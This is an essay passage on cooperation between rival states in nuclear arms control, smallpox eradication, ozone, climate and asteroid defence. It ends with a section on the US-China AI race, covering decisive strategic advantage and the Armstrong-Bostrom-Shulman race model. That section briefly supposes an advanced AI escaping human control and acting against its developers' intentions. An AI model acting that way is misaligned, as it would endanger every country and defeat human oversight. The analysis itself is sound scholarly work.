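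Neither side had a clear advantage under the treaty. The United States had more experience with underground testing, so it could more easily continue testing. The Soviet Union had tested the largest bombs, including one of about 50 megatons in 1961, and the physicist Edward Teller and other American critics complained that the ban would preserve the Soviet lead in very large weapons. But this lead had little military use, because a few smaller warheads could destroy the same city.

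The two governments had spent years discussing a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, seven times a year in its last proposal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, and negotiators in Moscow finished the partial ban in less than two weeks.

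The two bans make an unusually good comparison, because the leaders, the year and the danger were the same. Only the ban that did not need foreign inspectors succeeded, which supports the view that the refusal to allow inspections was the main obstacle. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a complete ban would also have restricted the Soviet Union's weapons development while it had only a seventh as many warheads as the United States.

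The treaty was also attractive because it reduced radioactive fallout, which by then was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and hindered countries that had not yet built an arsenal. Kennedy hoped it would hold back China, which had fallen out with Moscow and was preparing its first test. China and France refused to sign, and the Chinese government denounced the treaty as an attempt to protect the monopoly of countries that already had bombs. As in Snidal's model with three or more states, two rivals could each gain relative to other states by cooperating with each other.

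### Unequal ceilings and the Jackson amendment

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based ones. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers.

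| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could replace old land-based launchers with submarine ones, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, as long as its total did not rise.

On this count the Soviet Union was 648 launchers ahead, but the agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, or limit the number of warheads on each missile. American missiles had begun to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the United States had more than twice as many long-range warheads in total. It also had no plans to build more launchers during the five years, so the freeze mostly restricted Soviet construction.

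The Soviet Union stood to gain over time because its largest missiles were much bigger than the American ones and could eventually carry more warheads each. In 1973 it began testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Even an American who was content with the agreement as it stood in 1972 therefore had reason to worry about its effects ten years later.

In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 to add an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American long-range forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. This was a plain statement of relative-gains concern, although Jackson also distrusted Nixon's whole policy of better relations with Moscow and would have looked for ways to resist it anyway.

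Fear of cheating and refusal of inspection did not prevent the deal, because each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, without inspectors. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads partly because they could check launchers, and this made the Soviet Union look further ahead than it was.

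The next agreements formally met Jackson's demand for equal limits. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. The United States had fewer than that, so the limit gave it room to build, and Jackson complained that the ceiling was too high. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal limits and lowered them in stages, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the Senate never voted on it.

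The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 House Foreign Affairs Committee study, suggested that the plan's failure in 1946 should be instructive for SALT II. One large difference was that by 1972 neither side had a nuclear monopoly to surrender, so each could agree to stop roughly where it was without exposing itself.

### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for stopping ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. When he met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, the two came closer to abolishing their main weapons than any leaders had before. They discussed halving long-range forces in five years. The Americans proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and the two men briefly agreed that they were willing to give up nuclear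 weapons altogether.

Gorbachev's condition was that the United States confine its work on SDI to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused. According to the published American and Soviet records of the meeting, he compared SDI to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas in case somebody cheated, and offered to share it with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, since the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or machinery for dairies.

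The cuts would have made a one-sided defence more dangerous. If a hypothetical defence stopped nine warheads out of ten, 1,000 warheads from a Soviet arsenal of 10,000 would still get through, enough to destroy the United States, but only ten would get through from an arsenal of 100. Reagan asked why Gorbachev should object to a defence against missiles that no longer existed. But if the agreement broke down and both countries rebuilt their missiles, the one with a working defence could threaten the other at much lower risk to itself.

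Sharing the defence would have closed this gap if Gorbachev could have relied on the promise. A later president would have had to keep it, perhaps ten years on, when the Soviet Union had already scrapped its missiles and had little left to bargain with. That president would also have had a good reason to break it, because knowing exactly how a defence works makes it easier to defeat. Reagan seems to have meant the offer sincerely, but several of his own officials thought it was unrealistic.

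Soviet refusal of inspection does not explain the failure at Reykjavik. A few weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had agreed in Stockholm to foreign inspections of its military exercises, and at the summit Gorbachev favoured strict checks on the cuts. Fear of cheating did play a part, but ordinary monitoring would not have removed it. Gorbachev would have noticed at once if the Americans had failed to hand over the missile defence, but he could not have done much about it.

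Gorbachev may also have been bargaining, since tying the cuts to limits on SDI gave Reagan a reason to concede on SDI. In February 1987 he separated missiles in Europe from the package, and SDI continued. By then, Soviet scientists, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, were arguing that the defence would not work well and that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it cheaply. The advantage SDI might give the United States had seemed worth breaking up a summit over in October, but it looked smaller by the spring.

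### Unequal cuts to an equal zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

If the two governments had compared what each gave up, the Soviet Union should have refused the treaty, because it destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Comparing the arsenals before and after the treaty gives the same answer, because the Soviet Union also gave up a lead. In 1981, when the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not, Reagan proposed the same limit of zero and Moscow rejected it.

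By 1987 the United States had put missiles in Western Europe. The Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles that the treaty abolished could not reach Washington or New York. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles, but the treaty removed a threat to Soviet territory, while the threat it removed for the United States was to American allies. The Soviet Union may well have gained more, measured by the reduction in danger to each side's homeland.

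The Soviet Union also could not easily have used the 1,000 missiles to gain power over the United States. Together the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and a Soviet lead in one class of missile would not have protected Moscow from the other American weapons. This fits Powell's argument that a gap matters when a rival can use it. A simpler explanation is that Gorbachev trusted the Americans more than his predecessors had and needed to cut spending on weapons.

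The inspection problem of 1946 and 1963 had almost disappeared. Each side stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country and could visit declared bases at short notice. Because the treaty abolished the whole class, a single banned missile proved a violation, whereas under a numerical limit inspectors would have had to show that the total exceeded the limit.

### Parity and the end of New START

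The danger of nuclear war did not decide these negotiations by itself, since they failed in 1986, when arsenals were near their peak, and succeeded a year later. The danger probably helped bring about the test ban, which the two governments had discussed for years and agreed on soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

Rough parity seems to have made limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equality in both nuclear and conventional forces might have made a deal possible in 1946 by letting the two sides find a symmetrical bargain, though they warn that the period is a single observation. The test ban shows that parity isn't always necessary. The United States was far ahead in 1963, and the treaty did not remove that lead, but the Soviet Union could accept being behind as long as the treaty did not lock it into that position. In the other cases, each government worried mainly about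 becoming more exposed to the other at some stage of an agreement. Equal numbers were one way to reassure it, but the negotiators of 1972 reached agreement without them.

The effect of parity is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Spy satellites became available in the 1960s, just as the Soviet Union was catching up, and Gorbachev accepted inspectors as part of a wider change in Soviet policy. If parity was the important condition, the Soviet Union met it by building tens of thousands of warheads, so the limits arrived only after the arms race that Baruch and Gromyko had said they wanted to prevent.

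Later treaties set equal limits. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said that it would stay within the limits. The United States had already left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, when it accused Russia of building a banned missile and complained that the treaty did not bind China.

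New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump first called this a good idea, but when the treaty ended he said he wanted a new and better one instead. Russian officials said they would not exceed the old limits as long as Washington didn't. There have been gaps before, such as the one between 2009 and 2011, but the two governments were close to a new treaty then.

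China makes a new treaty harder to reach. It had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, by most outside estimates, and was adding to them quickly. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants as many as the United States, no set of ceilings can satisfy both governments unless China has none. With Russia at 1,550 and China at 600, the United States would need 2,150. Russia would then need 2,150 as well, which would raise the American requirement to 2,750, and so on without end. The United States could settle for matching Russia alone, as it did in New START, but some American strategists now argue that this would leave it too weak to deter both countries at once. China says that the two larger powers should make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

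## Why did rivals cooperate on smallpox and ozone more readily than on climate?

Rivals have a mixed record of cooperating against diseases, chemicals that damage the atmosphere, greenhouse gases and asteroids. Cooperation on these threats should be easier than on nuclear weapons, because it usually means spending money, whereas a state that gives up warheads gives up power over its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox in the middle of the Cold War, and nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that did most to destroy ozone. Greenhouse gas emissions, however, are higher than when governments began negotiating about them in the early 1990s.

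The four threats differ in ways that should matter to a state watching its rivals. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Cost of acting | Can a state turn the gains into power? | States that have to act | Who stands to be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | About $300 million in 1967–79 | Hardly, except through the virus itself | Every country with the disease | Mostly poor countries |
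| Ozone | Low once substitutes existed | A little, through chemical exports | About a dozen producers, later also China and India | Everyone, fair-skinned people most |
| Climate | High, and spread across the economy | Yes, through energy and industry | A few large emitters | Poor, hot countries most |
| Asteroids | A few hundred million dollars for a test | Little from tracking, more from deflection | One | Nobody knows until astronomers find the asteroid |

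### Two accounts of the difference

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), the economist Scott Barrett explains, without mentioning rivalry, why some of these treaties work. He treats protecting the ozone layer or the climate as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which countries can free-ride and are free not to sign.

In one of Barrett's examples, each of five countries can pay 4 to give 3 to every country, itself included. If all five pay, each gains 11. But a country that stops paying while the other four carry on gets 12. The four could threaten to stop as well, but they would get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Governments that can meet and renegotiate will therefore carry on, and the country thinking of stopping knows this in advance. Only two countries end up joining the treaty. Each gains 2 and stays in because the other would stop paying if it left.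 The three outsiders gain 6 each.

Suppose that each of 150 countries can pay 149 to give 1 to every country, including itself. All 150 can sustain this treaty because if one leaves, the rest no longer gain anything by paying, which makes their threat to stop believable. But when all 150 take part, each receives 150 and pays 149, a gain of only 1. Barrett concluded that members' threats to stop cooperating can hold nearly all the world's countries in a treaty only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

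A treaty's contribution can be small even when the danger is very serious, because it includes only what the treaty adds to what countries would do anyway. Barrett thought the benefits of banning ozone-destroying chemicals so far exceeded the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country followed.

In *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains* (2006), Frank Grundig built two models of cooperation between rivals concerned with relative gains. One covers goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying, and the other covers goods that countries can reserve for their partners, such as access to a market. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate change, and Grundig found that pattern. After reviewing other explanations for it, he concluded that neorealism applies to global warming.

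Relative-gains concerns can be a greater obstacle to cooperation when countries cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits, as a simpler calculation than Grundig's shows. If two of Barrett's five countries sign a trade agreement worth 2 to each, both pull ahead of the other three. If the same two pay for a cleaner atmosphere, each again gains 2, but the outsiders gain 6 each and pull ahead. Each payer falls behind the other four countries by an average of 3, so in Grieco's formula it would prefer no treaty if its sensitivity to gaps, *k*, is above two thirds. Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less among many states relied on outsiders not receiving the benefits.

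The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same thing. Suppose a country spends *c* and gets back *b*, while its rival also gets *b* but spends nothing. The country ends up *c* behind. If *k* is the weight it gives to falling behind, it acts only if *b* is greater than (1 + *k*)*c*. A country unconcerned with relative gains acts if *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* is twenty times *c*, the country acts unless *k* is above 19, and when *b* is half of *c*, it won't act alone whatever its *k*. Concern about a rival changes the outcome only when *b* is greater than *c*, but not by much.

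### Smallpox

At the 1958 World Health Assembly in Minneapolis, Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had just returned to the World Health Organization (WHO) after years of absence, and Zhdanov flattered his American hosts by quoting Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know smallpox only from history. The Assembly adopted the plan in 1959, but governments gave it little money, and the United States was more interested in malaria.

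In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved a larger smallpox eradication programme by a margin of two votes, after several rich members had objected to the expense. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran it from Geneva. The Soviet Union supplied most of the donated vaccine, about 1.4 billion doses by 1979. The United States donated about 190 million doses and also paid for a large campaign in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

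Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox at home decades earlier, but they still had to vaccinate their populations because a traveller could bring it back. The United States spent roughly $150 million a year on this in the late 1960s, about half of what the world programme cost between 1967 and 1979, so it could recover its contribution within months of stopping vaccination. The narrow vote in 1966 suggests that rich countries were tempted to let others pay, but the bill was small enough for the programme to go ahead anyway. The donors also could not leave the last infected countries to finish the job themselves, since one country that kept the disease would have left all the others at risk.

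The Soviet Union probably gained more from smallpox eradication than the United States, both in prestige and in safety, because it was much closer to the infected parts of Asia. There is little sign that Washington minded. This is consistent with the relative-gains argument, since Moscow could hardly turn either gain into power, but Barrett's account explains the cooperation without reference to the unequal gains. The smallpox case therefore favours Barrett's account, but only weakly, because no relative gain was serious enough to give anyone a reason to refuse.

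Ending smallpox vaccination made populations steadily more vulnerable and the virus more useful as a weapon, a possible source of relative advantage that went largely unnoticed at the time. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had gone on to produce large quantities of smallpox for military use. In 1966, a government looking for every way a rival might exploit success could have found a reason not to eradicate the disease, or at least to keep vaccinating.

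The United States and Russia still hold the only declared stocks of the smallpox virus. WHO's members planned to have them destroyed in the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed it. Both governments say they need live virus for research on vaccines and drugs. Each also has to consider that someone else may have kept an undeclared sample, which is a worry about cheating more than about relative gains.

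### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Americans, who then accounted for nearly half of world use, quickly cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community did not impose a similar ban, and its producers overtook American producers as exporters.

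By the mid-1980s each side wanted a treaty that resembled its existing policy. The United States first pushed for a ban on aerosols, which it had already accepted. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, under which its firms could have kept expanding production because their factories had capacity to spare. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had secretly found substitutes and were using the environment as a pretext to capture the market. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that European industry opposed the proposal that led to the final talks, and that Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped it pass.

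These look like relative-gains concerns, but bargaining over shares looks the same in Fearon's model. They delayed an agreement but did not prevent one. On 16 September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

Berejekian (1997), in *The Gains Debate*, uses prospect theory to explain the Community's changes of position. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. For example, most people prefer a certain gain of 50 to an even chance of gaining 100, but would rather take an even chance of losing 100 than accept a certain loss of 50. Berejekian argues that states behave similarly, pursuing absolute gains and avoiding risk in a gains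 frame, but pursuing relative gains and accepting risk in a losses frame.

On this view *k* rises when a government thinks it is losing, so it is not a fixed property of a relationship. If the Community took its growing exports as the starting point, it would see any limit as a loss and would look closely at what the Americans were losing. If it came to regard some regulation as certain, the same treaty could look like a gain. Berejekian reports that the theory correctly predicts both when the Community's preferences changed and what they changed to.

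Almost any treaty can be described as a gain or a loss, so the theory explains little without evidence of the frame that is independent of the behaviour itself. West Germany also faced strong domestic pressure over the environment at the time, and firms were making progress with substitutes, which lowered the cost of a ban for everyone.

Falkner (2005) describes the leading chemical firms as playing a constructive part in the ozone regime. These firms stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs. Substitutes cost more to make and could not compete until governments restricted CFCs, after which a few large companies could sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Its main European competitor, the British firm ICI, was also developing substitutes, so the American advantage Europeans had feared turned out to be modest.

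The American decision is easier to explain. Sunstein (2007) concludes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that acting alone was worthwhile for the United States and some other nations. In the condition above, *b* was so much larger than *c* that only an extraordinary fear of Europe or Japan could have changed the result.

Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, because skin cancer is a smaller danger to dark-skinned populations and CFC refrigerators were an affordable luxury. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. It also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them, which stopped factories from moving to those countries and made staying out expensive. Barrett credits this threat with deterring free-riding. It also accounts for the treaty's large membership, which Finus (2004) argues in *Modesty Pays* the standard free-rider model can't explain.

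China and India refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching, initially $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. American officials had at first resisted the fund because they feared it would set a precedent for larger transfers over climate change, a concern about cost. The ozone case as a whole supports Barrett's explanation, though Europe's early resistance is the best evidence for relative-gains concerns.

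### Climate

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound developed countries without also binding developing countries in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy.

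The US Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any climate treaty that required developed countries to limit emissions without requiring developing countries to do so too, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The second condition concerns only absolute gains, but the first could reflect concern about either absolute or relative gains. The resolution called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed", since their growing emissions could cancel out American cuts, and warned that the treaty might bring job losses and "trade disadvantages".

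The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to reduce its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–12. Barrett gives a forecast that emissions would be 4 per cent above the 1990 level by 2000, so the country would have had to cut them by at least a tenth, while China faced no limit. President Clinton said he would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" from key developing countries. In 2001 President Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy.

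Sevasti-Eleni Vezirgiannidou applied the relative-gains argument to the Kyoto Protocol in *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (2008). American opponents of the treaty used similar language. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *Kyoto Anniversary* that ratification would have imposed huge costs on the United States but not on China and other "rising competitors". Many Americans also feared that buying emission credits abroad would enrich China, although market data in an article by Anand suggest otherwise. Mark Purdon's *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) argues that such transfers may lead some states to hold back resources for future contingencies.

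Europe's behaviour gives this reading some support. The European Union accepted the Chinese exemption that the Senate rejected, and it had no military rivalry with China to make the gap alarming. But its targets were also cheaper to meet. Britain was replacing coal with gas for its own reasons, and the collapse of East German industry had sharply reduced Germany's emissions since 1990.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* traces American policy on both treaties to estimates of costs and benefits for the United States, which were very favourable for ozone and unfavourable for climate. Barrett adds that Kyoto resembled Montreal in several respects but had no trade sanctions or other means of deterring free-riders. Kyoto was also easy to block, because it needed ratification by countries with 55 per cent of the industrial countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States left, taking 36 per cent with it,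 the treaty needed 55 of the remaining 64 points, so Russia alone could block it. Russia ratified in 2004 after winning concessions.

Free-riding on climate is also harder to deter because the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain, as it was for the groups that failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

A later vote separates the two explanations better than Kyoto does. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and are powerful greenhouse gases. China received a slower timetable than the United States. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024) argued that such treatment gave China a competitive advantage. The Senate evidently shared some of this concern, because in 2022 it asked the State Department to seek China's reclassification as a developed country. But it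 ratified the amendment anyway, by 69 votes to 27. As with the original Montreal Protocol, the cost was low, American firms had replacements to sell, and the agreement included restrictions on trade with non-members, in this case from 2033.

In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its emissions from rising by about 2030 and raise the non-fossil share of its energy to about a fifth. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, objected that China would have to do nothing for 16 years. The announcement prepared the way for the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target.

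*Paris Agreement on Climate Change* argues that American negotiators wanted voluntary pledges partly to avoid new legal obligations, and that they had to build a leading group that included China, the largest emitter since 2006 and America's natural competitor. Voluntary pledges made agreement possible because neither side had to give up anything it could not take back, but for the same reason they gave neither side much assurance about what the other would do.

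The Byrd–Hagel resolution was written to cover later agreements as well as Kyoto. Yet the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* finds that the resolution seems to have played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. American opposition continued even though China now had a target, which met at least part of the Senate's complaint. President Trump did say in 2017 that the agreement was mostly about other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States. He took the country out, Joe Biden brought it back, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later.

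According to Renewable Matter's *World Reorganises Without US*, the United States also left the fund for climate damage in poorer countries in March 2025 and has scaled back its commitment to 66 multilateral instruments. China promised in September 2025 to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035.

A simple concern for relative gains doesn't explain the American retreat on climate very well, because it can justify opposite policies. Kennard and Melnick (2025), in *Divergent Decarbonization*, studied share prices after the 2024 election and found that Trump's victory hurt American green firms and raised the value of their Chinese competitors. A government that cared most about its position against China should have seen that as a reason to keep competing in green technology. It might instead have reasoned that a faster transition would send China more money, since China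 already dominates solar panels and batteries.

Both accounts would need revising if *Nationally Self-Interested Climate Change Mitigation* is right that most emission cuts benefit the country that makes them. The main obstacles to those cuts would then be domestic, such as companies and workers that depend on fossil fuels. The minority of cuts that cost a country more than they return would be in shipping, aviation and heavily traded industries such as steel, where a country that cuts emissions can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

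Relative gains have their most plausible role in climate, because energy costs affect a country's whole industrial base and the two largest emitters are strategic rivals. Grundig's comparison supports that role but doesn't establish it, because it has only three cases and climate differs from ozone in cost, uncertainty and the number of industries affected, as well as in what rivals could gain. Barrett's account implies that cooperation would be just as difficult if China were a close American ally, and the Kigali Amendment suggests that cost and enforcement mattered more than the gap in gains between rivals.

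### Asteroids

The United States could deflect a dangerous asteroid without waiting for anyone else to contribute. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over $300 million. Asteroid defence therefore fits Olson's exception to free-riding, in which one state will provide a good alone.

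Since the mid-2010s, observatories and space agencies have shared asteroid observations through the International Asteroid Warning Network, which grew out of discussions at the United Nations. A sister group of space agencies discusses how to respond. Chinese and Russian institutions take part alongside American ones. In January 2025 the network warned governments about 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably between 40 and 90 metres across, which had slightly more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the earth in December 2032. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February, then fell almost to zero as astronomers around the world reported more observations. The astronomers needed one another's measurements, and an asteroid's position has no military value.

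Spacecraft are different because rockets and guidance systems have obvious military uses. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or the Federal Bureau of Investigation certifies, among other things, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. This is almost purely a relative-gains policy. NASA can still take part in multilateral meetings, so the warning network can operate, but the amendment hinders a joint deflection mission. China is planning its own deflection test.

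Separate programmes do the United States little harm while no large asteroid is known to be on its way, and they give the world two countries able to act. The asteroid case therefore supports Barrett's explanation of why the work gets done and the relative-gains explanation of why the rivals do it separately. Neither government has yet had to decide whether to keep the restriction when an asteroid is going to hit.

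A smaller asteroid would also raise a dispute over harm that the warning network cannot settle. 2024 YR4 might have hit somewhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Pushing an asteroid so that it arrives earlier or later moves the impact point along such a line, so too weak a push could leave it heading for a different country. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a state able to steer an asteroid away from the earth could also steer one towards it. India and Nigeria, both near 2024 YR4's line, would have had to trust whichever power launched a spacecraft to deflect it.

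## Does advanced AI make a rival's lead more dangerous than a shared accident?

Smallpox and asteroids come from nature, and a state that fights them gains little power over its rivals. Advanced AI is a harder case because the same technology might cause a shared catastrophe and also give one state power over all the others. The United States and China lead its development and are already military rivals, and armed forces can use AI for cyberattacks, intelligence and drones. Snidal found that relative gains matter less among many states, but that is little reassurance when only two states lead.

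Much of the argument is about future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at least as well as the most competent humans on most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms those humans. A few researchers think AGI already exists, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

The accident that worries people most is a loss of control, in which humans can no longer constrain a system that acts against their intentions. A powerful enough system would then endanger every country, whichever one had built it. The danger from a rival is that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A government that mainly fears the accident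 has reason to slow down together with its rival, while one that mainly fears the rival's lead has reason to hurry, even if it has to take fewer precautions.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for hurrying in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought China could still develop it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his prediction that those who have it will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would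 Undermine America's National Security* describes this as the commission's top recommendation.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: developers can build AGI soon, controlling it first gives a decisive strategic advantage, a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other state is racing or probably will. The argument needs all four. If a lead in AI were never decisive, for example, falling behind would be like having a slower-growing economy than a rival, which is unwelcome but rarely an emergency.

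This is a relative-gains argument in Powell's sense. Americans can accept it without resenting Chinese success if they expect China to use its lead against them.

Supporters of racing also argue that speed can help prevent accidents. Researchers may only be able to learn how to control very capable systems by studying them, and they may need such systems to help with the research. If so, slower development would also mean slower progress on safety. Aschenbrenner added that a country that hurries now can build a lead that gives it time to be careful later, when care matters most. If the United States were twelve months ahead and found that its next system needed nine months of extra safety work, it could do the work and still finish three months before China. If it were only two months ahead, it would have to choose between the work and the lead.

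### Enmity and precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing between speed and care. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

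A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a rival would succeed safely with probability 0.9. A team with an enmity of 0.2 values that prospect at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it would want to overtake the rival only if its own AI had more than a 72 per cent chance of being safe. A team with an enmity of 1 values the prospect at zero, so it would want to overtake at any level of risk short of certain disaster.

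Enmity is similar to *k* in Grieco's formula, and it does not specify why a rival's success is bad. A team might resent losing or expect the winner to conquer it. Armstrong and colleagues do not model enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and *µ* is 1. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If both teams take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by 1 percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about 1 point, which is worth 0.01 × *e*. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The cut therefore benefits the team when enmity (*e*) is above 0.5.

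With an enmity of 1, both teams cut their safety levels to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the race becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. With an enmity of 0.5 or less, both teams take every precaution.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
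|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, because each extra competitor makes a careful team less likely to win. This contrasts with Snidal's result. But more teams can make disaster less likely when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

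Surprisingly, the safest teams in every row of the table are those that know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a competitor close behind has less room for precautions. This complicates arms control, which usually relies on each side seeing what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The teams in their model cannot sign agreements or attack each other, so it leaves out most of the reasons governments want information.

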